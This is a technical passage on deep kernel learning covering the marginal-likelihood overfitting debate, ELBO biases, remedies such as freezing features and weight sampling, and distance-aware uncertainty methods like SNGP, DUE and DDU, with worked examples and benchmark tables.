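*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) traces the idea to Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Geoffrey Hinton. In 2007 they pretrained a deep belief network, an early type of deep network that learns layer by layer without labels, then put a GP on top and fine-tuned the whole model with the marginal likelihood. Roberto Calandra and colleagues dropped the pretraining in *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression* (2014). They built on David MacKay's observation that transforming the inputs before GP regression is equivalent to choosing a new kernel, so one can learn the transformation as part of the kernel. In 2016 Wilson, Hu, Salakhutdinov and Xing introduced the name "deep kernel learning" and used KISS-GP to scale to larger datasets. They extended the method to classification and multiple outputs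 the same year with SVDKL.

The simplest related model is the neural linear model, whose base kernel is an inner product of features. This makes it Bayesian linear regression on the network's last hidden layer. It takes as little computation as regression on random Fourier features, but as with any finite set of features, its uncertainty can vanish even far from the data. Ober and Rasmussen found in a 2019 benchmark that it needs considerable tuning to do well in regression.

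### End to end, fine-tuned or frozen

There are three common ways to train the network and the GP. End-to-end training starts the network from random weights and uses the GP objective throughout. Fine-tuning first trains the network as usual, then fits the GP layer to its features, and finally trains both jointly. The frozen version skips the joint stage, so the GP objective sets only the kernel and the GP's own parameters.

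End-to-end training is the most difficult. *Active Learning for Manifold Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) warns that the joint objective has poor local optima and that the network can overfit where data are sparse. On CIFAR-10, Ober and colleagues obtained 63% accuracy end to end, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned version, 78% for the frozen one and 79% for an ordinary network. These models passed ten features to the GP. With 50 features, end-to-end training never exceeded 10%, the chance level for ten classes.

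Freezing the feature extractor suits problems with little data, if the features can be learned from other data. In *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, Zakirov and Tkačik (2025) predicted how 86 cells in a mouse retina respond to images. They trained the feature extractor on 490 simulated cells, froze it, and then used marginal likelihood to fit a linear layer and the GP settings separately for each real cell. This model had a better NLL than a GP with an RBF kernel on the raw images. Their plots also show some uncertainty remaining in the model's predictions where data are dense, though only for one cell and along one direction in image space.

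### A kernel made of learned features

*Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* returns to the inner-product kernel, $k(x,x')=\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$, but trains the network on the exact marginal likelihood. The network has $p$ outputs, 64 in the main experiments on tabular data. If $\Phi$ is the matrix of features for all $n$ training points and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the small matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$, the log-determinant is

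$$\log|K+\sigma_n^2I| = \sum_{i=1}^{p}\log(\lambda_i+\sigma_n^2) + (n-p)\log\sigma_n^2$$

Computation therefore grows linearly with $n$. To save more time, the method learns the weights on four subsets of up to 20,000 points and then predicts using all the data. The subsets must be larger than those needed for a standard kernel, partly to avoid overfitting.

Training took only 32 seconds on 51,500 CT scan slices, and the method reached a mean squared error of 0.0024, compared with 0.116 for an SVGP and 0.016 for a GP that uses only each test point's nearest neighbours. However, the nearest-neighbour GP was more accurate on four of the eight regression datasets. On CIFAR-10, the method's error was 28.9%, worse than the 23.0% quoted for the original DKL.

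The paper also proves that the model is consistent, meaning that the expected squared difference between its function and the true function goes to zero as $n$ and $p$ grow. The proof first shows that some network can approximate the $p$ most important components of a suitable kernel as closely as desired. The resulting posterior is then close to that of an exact GP, which concentrates on the true function.

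The theorem's conditions are demanding: the true function must be smooth enough for its number of inputs, $p$ must not grow too fast relative to the network's error, and training must find a good network, which the paper leaves as an open problem. The theorem averages the error over inputs distributed like the training data, so it gives no guarantee about the variance elsewhere. The regression experiments report only squared error, so they don't show whether the variance is accurate there either. The stated reason for omitting calibration results is that a final recalibration step, which multiplies all variances by one number, largely determines the calibration. This step can correct the average size of the variances, but it can't change which inputs have larger variances than others.

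### Does the marginal likelihood prevent overfitting?

The 2016 DKL paper argued that the marginal likelihood calibrates a deep kernel's complexity automatically, "without the need for regularization or cross-validation". Ober and colleagues dispute this. Their argument starts by taking the signal variance out of the kernel matrix:

$$K+\sigma_n^2I = \sigma_f^2A, \qquad A = \hat{K}+\hat\sigma_n^2I$$

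Here $\hat K$ holds correlations instead of covariances, and $\hat\sigma_n^2=\sigma_n^2/\sigma_f^2$. For $N$ training points, the log marginal likelihood without its constant becomes

$$-\frac{N}{2}\log\sigma_f^2 - \frac12\log|A| - \frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives the best signal variance:

$$\hat\sigma_f^2 = \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

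Substituting this into the last term, which measures fit, gives exactly $-N/2$ for every kernel with an adjustable signal variance, however well the kernel suits the data. Any difference between two fully trained kernels must therefore come from the other two terms, which together form the complexity penalty.

The proof is correct, but the next step is disputed. Ober and colleagues argue that training cannot reduce $\sigma_f^2$ much without damaging the fit, so it mainly reduces $\log|A|$. A sufficiently flexible kernel can do this by making all the training points highly correlated, including points that should not be.

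Wilson and colleagues reply that $\hat\sigma_f^2$ is not a constant. It depends on the targets and on every other kernel setting, so substituting it into the objective leaves the following loss to minimize:

$$\frac{N}{2}\log\left(\frac1N\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}\right) + \frac12\log|A|$$

The first term measures fit in a different form. It rises when the correlations in $A$ make the targets improbable, so the objective still balances fit against complexity, as it does when used to set a plain GP's lengthscale.

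### A test with two points

Two noise-free points are enough to check both arguments. Let $r$ be their correlation under the deep kernel. If both targets are 1, the best signal variance is $1/(1+r)$ and the loss is $\frac12\log\frac{1-r}{1+r}$. If the targets are 1 and −1, the best signal variance is $1/(1-r)$ and the loss is $\frac12\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}$.

| Correlation $r$ | Log-determinant term | Signal-variance term, equal targets | Loss, equal targets | Signal-variance term, opposite targets | Loss, opposite targets |
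|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.144 | −0.405 | −0.549 | 0.693 | 0.549 |
| 0.9 | −0.830 | −0.642 | −1.472 | 2.303 | 1.472 |
| 0.99 | −1.959 | −0.688 | −2.647 | 4.605 | 2.647 |

Wilson and colleagues are right for opposite targets, where correlating the points increases the loss because the signal-variance term more than cancels the gain from the determinant. For equal targets, the loss falls without limit as $r$ approaches 1, and nothing in the objective stops the network from mapping both inputs to the same feature. Training therefore encourages the network to collapse inputs that share a label and discourages it from collapsing inputs with different labels.

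For a pair of points with targets $a$ and $b$, the loss is lowest when their correlation is $r = 2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.8 for targets of 1 and 0.5. So the best correlation depends on the targets, not on how similar the inputs are. A kernel with one lengthscale cannot give every pair its best correlation, and although a large network can come much closer, it also fits the noise in the targets by doing so.

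The two-point test doesn't rule out the high correlation between all points that Ober and colleagues saw in practice, because correlation can lower the loss in many more ways on a larger dataset. For example, with 200 noise-free points, half with target 1 and half with target −1, the loss is 0 if all points are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.999 within each label and 0.99 across labels lowers it to −671. Keeping the 0.999 but removing all correlation across labels would lower it further, to −1,140. The fit term does favour separating the labels, as Wilson and colleagues say, but a kernel that correlates nearly all points still has a far lower loss than one that correlates none, so training can easily settle on it.

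Changing the objective doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to collapse. *Learning Kernels by Alignment for Multiclass Bayes Classification* (2026) describes kernel alignment, which measures how closely the kernel matrix matches $\mathbf{y}\mathbf{y}^\top$, whose entries are 1 for pairs with the same label and −1 for pairs with different labels. For two points with the same label, alignment rises from 0.71 at $r=0$ to its maximum of 1 at $r=1$. Complete collapse within a label is again the best solution, but the gain is bounded.

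### Experiments on small regression problems

Ober and colleagues first trained an exact deep kernel on 200 noisy points from a one-dimensional function, drawn from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. They used a small network with two features and trained for 10,000 steps, using all the data at each step. The fitted function was jagged and fluctuated wildly outside the data, and the learned correlations were close to 1 across the whole range. The same network trained on squared error overfitted less.

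The fit term settled near −100, as the proposition implies for 200 points. In runs with a lower learning rate, the correct kernel, a squared exponential, had a log marginal likelihood of −89.3. Two deep kernels from different random starts reached −45.7 and −23.4, and the higher-scoring one had the stronger correlations. The log marginal likelihood was therefore 66 units higher for an overfitted kernel than for the correct one.

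They then used five standard regression datasets from the UCI repository, with 20 random splits of each. The table gives the training objective per data point (the log marginal likelihood or the ELBO) and the test log-likelihood, which is the negative of the NLL, so higher is better. "Full" means every step used all the training data, and "batch" means each step used a random batch of 32 or 100 data points.

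| Dataset (points) | Objective, DKL full | Objective, DKL batch | Test, plain GP | Test, network batch | Test, DKL full | Test, DKL batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (506) | 2.47 | 0.47 | −0.33 | −5.61 | −67.55 | −1.12 |
| Energy (768) | 3.01 | 1.21 | 0.15 | 0.62 | −2.63 | 1.22 |
| Power (9,568) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Kin40K (40,000) | 1.41 | 2.62 | 0.33 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
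| Protein (45,730) | −0.32 | −0.35 | −1.00 | −1.14 | −1.86 | −1.29 |

On four of the five datasets, full-batch training reached a better objective but a worse test score than small-batch training. The exception is Kin40K, where the full-batch model ran for only 8,000 steps, compared with about 57,600 for the small-batch model, and may not have finished training. Ober and colleagues conclude that DKL succeeds because of the noise from small batches rather than a better marginal likelihood.

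The comparison on Boston and Energy is confounded because the full-batch models used an exact GP and the others used inducing points. On Power and Protein, all the models used inducing points, and the results show the same pattern with smaller differences. Whether DKL does worse than an ordinary network also depends on the dataset. When both were trained on full batches, DKL had a worse test log-likelihood than the network on Energy, Power and Protein, but a better one on Boston and Kin40K.

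### Experiments on images

The larger tests used CIFAR-10 and UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs labelled with age. All models were versions of ResNet-18, and the results are averages over three runs. On UTKFace, raising the batch size from 100 to 200 increased the fine-tuned model's ELBO from 1.03 to 1.43 and lowered its test error from 0.38 to 0.34 (in standard deviations of age). But its test log-likelihood fell from −4.74 to −10.43 because its error bars became far too narrow.

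The ordinary network did much worse, at −48.73. Its error was 0.04 on the training set and 0.40 on the test set. Its noise level came from the training error, so a typical test age was about ten standard deviations from the prediction.

The next table compares test log-likelihoods for small and large batches (100 and 500 images on CIFAR-10). "Augmented" means training also used randomly cropped and mirrored images. The ordinary network received extra training so that the GP models had no advantage in the number of steps.

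| Data | Fine-tuned DKL, small → large | Frozen DKL, small → large | Ordinary network, small → large |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | −4.74 → −10.43 | −7.55 → −5.36 | −53.72 → −48.48 |
| UTKFace, augmented | −0.76 → −1.55 | −0.92 → −0.63 | −1.22 → −2.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.13 → −1.45 | −1.14 → −1.07 | −2.30 → −2.88 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | −0.64 → −0.84 | −0.68 → −0.67 | −0.90 → −1.38 |

In every row, larger batches made the fine-tuned model perform worse but did not harm the frozen one. The effect is largest on UTKFace without augmentation, but that result is also the least certain, because the two fine-tuned scores have standard errors of 1.35 and 2.94. The result with augmentation has much smaller standard errors (0.03 and 0.17) and supports the same conclusion.

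On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, the fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed at 79%, so only its predicted probabilities got worse. For the images it misclassified, the average log-probability of the correct class fell from −5.24 to −6.63, equivalent to a drop in probability from about 0.5% to 0.1%.

Ober and colleagues describe last-layer Bayesian inference with large batches as worse than not being Bayesian at all, but their results support a narrower claim, that the harm comes from letting the GP objective change the features for too long with too little noise. Fine-tuned DKL beat the ordinary network with extra training in every row of the table, and lost only to a network that had stopped training earlier (−0.70 on augmented CIFAR-10). Frozen DKL, which is also Bayesian only in its last layer, did slightly better than that network.

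Wilson and colleagues reply that full-batch DKL regularly works well, even on small datasets, and point to its wide use in science and engineering. Their note has no new experiments and does not explain the falling test scores. Both sides accept that a deep kernel can overfit, so they disagree mainly about how often this happens and how much care training needs.

### When the objective is the ELBO

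All the image experiments maximized an ELBO, which introduces errors that the exact marginal likelihood does not have. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, studied these errors in Bayesian linear regression with fixed features, where they could compare each approximation with the exact answer. They proved that the form of the approximate posterior biases the estimated signal and noise variances. A diagonal covariance, which treats all weights as independent, makes the signal variance too small and the noise variance too large, so the model underfits. A low-rank covariance, which allows almost no uncertainty outside a few directions, has the opposite effect, so the model overfits. In their simulations with 20 data points and 1,024 random Fourier features, both biases shrank as the covariance became more flexible. More data also reduced them.

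The diagonal result applies most directly to GP layers with independent weights, such as SIKA-GP from the previous section. If the result carries over to learned features, these layers should overestimate the noise. Harvey and colleagues conjecture that the ELBO overfits with inducing points, because they also restrict the posterior to a low-rank structure.

The two-point example casts doubt on this conjecture. With outputs 1 and 0.5 and the other settings fixed, the exact marginal likelihood is highest when the noise variance is zero. With a single inducing point at 0.5, the ELBO is highest at a noise variance of 0.51, so the model underfits. Unlike a low-rank covariance over weights, an inducing-point posterior keeps the prior variance that the inducing points do not explain. The ELBO's penalty for this variance grows as the noise variance shrinks.

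A deep kernel can also reduce this penalty by moving the training features closer to the inducing points, so training favors clustered features for a second reason. The paper therefore gives good reason not to treat the ELBO as a neutral substitute for the marginal likelihood, but its theorems do not explain the overfitting on UTKFace, where the network itself was changing.

### Remedies

Small batches are the easiest remedy, but the batch size then has to be tuned on held-out data, which the marginal likelihood was supposed to make unnecessary. Wilson and colleagues also suggest weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but it is not enough by itself. Ober and colleagues used a small amount in all the deep models on the UCI datasets, and the full-batch versions still overfitted.

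Freezing the features removes the problem, because the GP objective then sets only a few kernel parameters, as in a plain GP. *DTI-GP* (2025), a model that predicts which drugs bind to which proteins, accepts Ober and colleagues' diagnosis and freezes most of its representation. It describes molecules by fixed chemical fingerprints and proteins by 512 numbers from a pretrained model, and trains the rest in small batches. However, a frozen network keeps the distances its earlier training produced, including any effects of overfitting. Freezing also doesn't stop the network from mapping unfamiliar inputs to familiar features. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) addresses this separate problem by limiting how far the network can stretch distances.

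Wilson and colleagues recommend the conditional marginal likelihood, which Lotfi and colleagues proposed in 2022. The ordinary log marginal likelihood is a sum over training examples, in which each term is the log-probability of one target given the targets before it. The early terms measure how well the prior predicts with hardly any data, and can penalize a model that would have learned quickly. The conditional version drops the first $m$ terms:

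$$\log p(y_{m+1},\dots,y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_m) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

According to Wilson and colleagues, this improved DKL in Lotfi and colleagues' experiments, especially on small datasets. They present it mainly as a remedy for underfitting, and it doesn't remove the incentive to collapse. For two noise-free points with equal targets of 1 and a signal variance of 1, the negative log-probability of the second target given the first is, apart from a constant,

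$$\frac12\log(1-r^2) + \frac{1-r}{2(1+r)}$$

This still falls without limit as $r$ approaches 1. The GP predicts the second target from the first, but the network has trained on both. The retina model of Zakirov and Tkačik comes closer to a held-out test, because its feature extractor never trains on the cells the model later predicts.

The most thorough remedy is to treat the weights as uncertain too and average predictions over many samples of them. On the 200-point problem, Ober and colleagues sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but compute-intensive method that needs the full dataset at every step. The overfitting disappeared, and the uncertainty outside the data was even larger than with the squared-exponential kernel.

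For images they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes less computation. It adds noise to ordinary training steps and keeps some of the resulting networks as samples. The test log-likelihood on UTKFace rose from −4.74 for the fine-tuned model to 0.42. But an ordinary network with sampled weights reached 0.39, so nearly all the improvement came from the sampling rather than the GP. The GP mattered more on CIFAR-10, where the sampled version scored −1.11 with it and −1.89 without it. Sampling added little there, since the fine-tuned model had already reached −1.13. Each prediction also takes 50 passes through the network instead of one, ten times as many as a deep ensemble of five networks.

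## Keeping distances between inputs in the learned features

A network trained to classify can discard information that does not help separate its classes. An unfamiliar input may differ from the training data only in that discarded information. The network then maps it to features close to those of the training data, and the GP's variance is low. Researchers call this feature collapse.

Suppose a network has to separate limes from lemons using two measurements, colour and surface roughness. The training set has one lime with colour 0 and one lemon with colour 1, both with roughness 0. The lime has label −1 and the lemon has label 1. As in the first worked example, the lengthscale and signal variance are 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. The test input is a yellow tennis ball with colour 1 and roughness 10.

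| Kernel acts on | Mean for the ball | Variance for the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and roughness | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour alone | 0.80 | 0.087 |

Roughness never varied in training, so a network that discards it classifies the fruit just as well. Such a network gives the ball the same prediction as the training lemon.

In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) plot the same effect in a trained network. They trained it to separate two clusters in the plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. Without constraints, the network squeezed the plane almost onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed among the features of one class. They attribute the collapse to the DKL objective, using the same determinant argument as Ober and colleagues. That argument covers only training inputs,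 since only they enter the determinant. Unfamiliar inputs collapse because the network applies the same compression to them.

### Distance awareness

Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty, such as variance or entropy, depends monotonically on an input's average distance from the training data. They justify this property with a worst-case argument. Let $P$ be the probability that an input comes from the same domain as the training data, and assume nothing about the labels of inputs from elsewhere. For $K$ classes, the prediction with the smallest worst-case penalty is

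$$p(y|x) = P\,p_{\text{in}}(y|x) + (1-P)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the prediction learned from the training data. With ten classes, a learned confidence of 0.9 and $P=0.2$, the confidence should fall to 0.26.

Distance is a way to estimate the $P$ that the theorem requires, but it works only if it reflects what makes an input unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is also pessimistic. A pickup truck is not one of the CIFAR-10 classes, but "truck" is still a better answer than a uniform guess.

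An ordinary output layer computes logits as inner products between features and weights, so its confidence depends on distance from the decision boundary. The layer does not estimate $P$, and its confidence can be very high far from any data. A GP layer with a squared-exponential kernel fixes this in feature space, but the network beneath it must keep distances in feature space related to distances between inputs.

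### A two-sided bound

The usual requirement is the bi-Lipschitz condition. For a feature extractor $h$ and any two inputs, it demands

$$L_1\|x-x'\| \le \|h(x)-h(x')\| \le L_2\|x-x'\|$$

with $0<L_1<L_2$. The lower bound stops the network from merging different inputs. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from causing a large jump in the features.

Residual networks offer a simple way to get both bounds. Each block computes $x+g(x)$, so it adds a learned correction to its input. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant $a<1$, meaning that $\|g(x)-g(x')\| \le a\|x-x'\|$ for all pairs. The correction can then cancel at most a fraction $a$ of the difference between two inputs, or add at most that much to it. By the triangle inequality,

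$$(1-a)\|x-x'\| \le \|x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\| \le (1+a)\|x-x'\|$$

The output of one block is the input to the next, so the factors multiply. After $L$ blocks, $L_1=(1-a)^L$ and $L_2=(1+a)^L$. The table gives the values for 16 blocks.

| $a$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.185 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.000015 | 657 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-16}$ | 28,844 |

With $a=0.5$, two inputs 100 units apart could end up 0.0015 apart in feature space. A kernel with a lengthscale of 1 would give them a correlation of 0.999999, so the guarantee permits almost complete collapse. This worst case requires every block to shrink the same difference by the maximum amount. A smaller $a$ tightens the bounds, but each block then does little more than copy its input, which limits what the network can learn.

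### Where the guarantee lapses

At $a=1$ the lower bound is zero. For example, $g(x)=-x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and makes the block output zero for every input.

In practice, image models go well beyond this point. SNGP limits the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Liu and colleagues set the limit to 6 for a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels per layer, and van Amersfoort and colleagues used 3. Both groups advise or use the smallest limit that preserves accuracy. For dense layers, which connect every input to every output, Liu and colleagues found that 0.95 to 1 is enough.

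The true stretch can also exceed the nominal limit. For convolutions larger than 1×1, van Amersfoort and colleagues estimate the spectral norm with a method that gives a lower bound, so rescaling may not shrink the layer enough. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel during training, adds more stretch. In trained Wide ResNets, they found that the Lipschitz constants of batch normalization layers reached about 12, and 95% of the constants for single channels were above 1. Their model limits the batch normalization layers too, whereas SNGP limits only the convolutions.

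The reduction in dimension also means that no lower bound can hold for all possible images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and this Wide ResNet passes 640 features to the GP. A continuous map into fewer dimensions must send some different inputs to the same point. A lower bound may still hold roughly for natural images, which fill only a small part of pixel space. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis in which Lewis Smith and colleagues concluded that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances in the coarse, low-frequency part of an image.

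### SNGP step by step

SNGP combines this limit on the hidden layers with a GP output layer built from random Fourier features. Training and prediction take six steps:

1. Draw the random weights of the Fourier features once and freeze them.
2. For each batch, take an ordinary gradient step on the classification loss plus a penalty on large output weights.
3. Estimate the spectral norm $s$ of each hidden weight matrix $W$ by power iteration. Multiply a vector by $W^\top$, scale it to length 1, and multiply it by $W$. The length of the result is the estimate.
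4. If $s$ exceeds the limit $c$, replace $W$ with $cW/s$.
5. In the last pass through the data, build up the inverse of the Laplace covariance batch by batch, starting from the identity matrix. Then invert the result.
6. For a new input, compute the logits and their variance, shrink the logits with the scaling formula given earlier (known as the mean-field approximation), and apply the softmax.

A matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged has a spectral norm of 3. Starting from a vector halfway between the axes, power iteration estimates this norm as 2.86 after one iteration and 2.998 after two. SNGP runs only one iteration per training step. With $c=0.95$, step 4 would divide the whole matrix by about 3.2, while with $c=6$ it would leave the matrix unchanged.

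If an input is far from the data in feature space, its logits are near zero and its variance is near the maximum, so the prediction is close to uniform, as the worst-case argument requires.

Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced SNGP in a 2020 conference paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. In their tests, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten.

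The 2022 version adds a signal variance, which Liu and colleagues tune on held-out data. It multiplies the GP's variance by the same factor everywhere, so they compare it to temperature scaling, which rescales an ordinary network's confidence with one fitted number. Some of SNGP's advantage in calibration may therefore come from this tuning and not from distance awareness.

### Two moons and CIFAR-10

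The clearest demonstration of SNGP uses the two moons dataset, which has two crescent-shaped classes of 500 points each in the plane. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer residual network and compared it with an exact GP on the raw coordinates. A deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions with random units switched off, gave high uncertainty only near the boundary between the classes and made confident predictions for a separate cluster of unfamiliar points. With a GP layer but no spectral normalization, uncertainty still largely followed the boundary. SNGP's uncertainty rose away from both moons, much as the exact GP's did.

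This problem suits the theory unusually well because the network has dense layers, for which a limit below 1 is practical, and because it expands two coordinates to 128 instead of compressing thousands of pixels.

CIFAR-10 is a harder test. Liu and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, with and without each component. "Corrupted" images are test images with added noise, blur and similar damage. The unfamiliar inputs are photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

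| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.153 | 1.042 | 0.946 |
| Spectral normalization only | 96.0% | 0.027 | 0.150 | 1.019 | 0.945 |
| GP layer only | 95.8% | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.761 | 0.964 |
| SNGP (both) | 95.7% | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.745 | 0.960 |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.4% | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.768 | 0.947 |

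Nearly all the improvement comes from the GP layer. Adding spectral normalization to it changes the NLL on corrupted data by 0.016, less than the reported variation between runs (0.026 to 0.039), and slightly lowers the AUROC. On CIFAR-100, the two versions again perform nearly the same, with AUROCs of 0.835 and 0.846 on SVHN, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of about 0.02.

In the 2020 paper, by contrast, a GP layer alone did worse than the ordinary network, with an NLL of 1.380 against 1.059 on corrupted images. Adding spectral normalization lowered this to 0.935 and reduced ECE on clean images from 0.029 to 0.018. The tuned signal variance is a plausible reason for the different results, because it can correct a badly scaled GP layer without changing the features. But the setups differed in other ways too, since even the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images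 rose from 72.9% in the 2020 paper to 79.0% in the later one.

The later results probably mean that a Wide ResNet already keeps CIFAR-10 and SVHN images apart reasonably well, so a loose limit on its weights has little effect. Spectral normalization has a larger effect in other settings, including a text task. Liu and colleagues also trained a convolutional network to recognize ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested it on 60 classes discovered later. Spectral normalization alone reduced ECE from 0.049 to 0.025, the GP layer alone reduced it to 0.041, and the two together reduced it to 0.019. The network still detected the new bacteria poorly, with AUROC rising only from 0.640 to 0.672.

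Like standard DKL, SNGP does not model uncertainty about the features. An ensemble of ten SNGP models addresses this. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ECE on corrupted data to 0.042, less than half that of an ordinary ensemble, and raised the AUROC on SVHN to 0.967. An ensemble with GP layers but no spectral normalization did just as well, at 0.041 and 0.970.

### DUQ, DUE and DDU

Three related methods use the same idea with different output layers or constraints. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns a centre for each class in feature space and measures uncertainty as the distance to the nearest centre. To prevent collapse, it adds a gradient penalty, which is the squared difference between the size of the gradient with respect to each training input and a fixed target. The penalty discourages gradients near zero,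 which would make the model insensitive to changes in the input, and very large ones, which would make it too sensitive.

The penalty is only a soft constraint, and it slows training, which has to differentiate through a gradient. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that training took 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary network. Liu and colleagues also argue that in a residual network, forcing the gradient of $x+g(x)$ to have size 1 can push $g$ towards zero, so that the block only copies its input.

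In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), a form of variational DKL with spectral normalization and residual connections. Before training, DUE computes features for a random subset of images, clusters them and places the inducing points at the cluster centres. It sets the initial lengthscale to the average distance between features. Ten inducing points are enough on CIFAR-10, and one pass through the data takes 107 seconds instead of 103.

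DUE also avoids variance starvation, the weakness of random Fourier features described earlier. In a one-dimensional regression problem, SNGP's error bars in a region without data were wide after 1,000 observations but very narrow after a million, while DUE's barely changed.

To show that the constraint matters, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two older DKL models with and without it and measured how well their uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN. With the constraint, the AUROC of SVDKL rose from 0.498, no better than guessing, to 0.959, and that of GPDNN rose from 0.876 to 0.958. But the architecture may account for much of the gain. The unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older network without residual connections, while the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet, and an ordinary Wide ResNet with neither a GP nor a constraint already scored 0.932.

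In the same experiments, DUE scored 0.958, compared with 0.940 for both SNGP and DUQ and 0.967 for an ensemble of five models. DUE's lead over SNGP is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues obtained 0.960 for SNGP on the same two datasets.

A medical benchmark gives DUE stronger support. It has about 750 infants, and the task is to predict how much a treatment would change each child's outcome. DUE predicts the outcomes with and without treatment jointly. The variance of their difference is

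$$\text{Var}[y_1-y_0] = \text{Var}[y_1]+\text{Var}[y_0]-2\,\text{Cov}[y_1,y_0]$$

so the calculation needs the covariance between two inputs, which separate error bars do not provide. When DUE handed a random 10% of cases to an expert, its error on the rest was 0.91. Handing over the 10% with the highest variance reduced it to 0.48. For an ensemble of five networks designed for this kind of problem, the error fell from 1.14 to 0.76.

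Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalization, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class instead of using a GP. An input whose features have low density under these Gaussians has high epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the softmax probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty separately, so an ambiguous but familiar image can have high density and high entropy.

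### Finding errors on corrupted images

A method can distinguish house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs even if its uncertainty doesn't indicate where the classifier makes errors. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether each method's uncertainty separates correct predictions from errors as images become more corrupted. They call this calibration, but it concerns only the ranking of predictions, not the gap between confidence and accuracy that ECE measures. Two of their datasets, Cityscapes and CARLA, require classifying every pixel of a street scene. They applied artificial corruptions to Cityscapes and varied the rain and time of day in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

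| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (softmax entropy) | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100 or Cityscapes. SNGP beat the ordinary network on three datasets and matched it on CARLA, so the paper's claim that SNGP consistently beats it is slightly too strong. SNGP did worse than the ensemble on all four datasets, though only narrowly on Cityscapes.

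DDU's density was a worse guide to errors than the ordinary network's entropy in every case, and worse than guessing on CARLA. Postels and colleagues explain that density in feature space does not depend on the prediction. An image can have familiar features and still lie on the boundary between two classes, or have unusual features that make no difference to its class. SNGP does better because its uncertainty comes from the predicted probabilities, which combine the logits with the variance. DDU's designers, however, intended density to detect unfamiliar inputs and used entropy to detect ambiguous ones.

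Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of each constraint on rotated handwritten digits. If preserving distance improves uncertainty, a stronger constraint should help. The correlation between the constraint's strength and how well the uncertainty ranked errors was −0.83 for DUQ, 0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for DDU, so a stronger penalty made DUQ's ranking worse. The experiment used a small multilayer perceptron, which normally has no residual connections. Without those connections, limiting the weights gives no lower bound on distances, so the result is stronger evidence against the constraint as a general remedy than against the theory for residual networks.

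### Is pixel distance the right distance?

Postels and colleagues suspect that the underlying problem is the choice of distance. Spectral normalization controls Euclidean distance between inputs, which for images means distance between pixel values. If a CIFAR-10 image has values between 0 and 1, brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image by $0.1\sqrt{3072}=5.5$, while changing every value in a 5-by-5 patch by 0.5 moves it by only $0.5\sqrt{75}=4.3$. A network that preserved these distances would place the brighter copy farther from the original than the copy with the changed patch, even though the patch may contain the detail that identifies the object.

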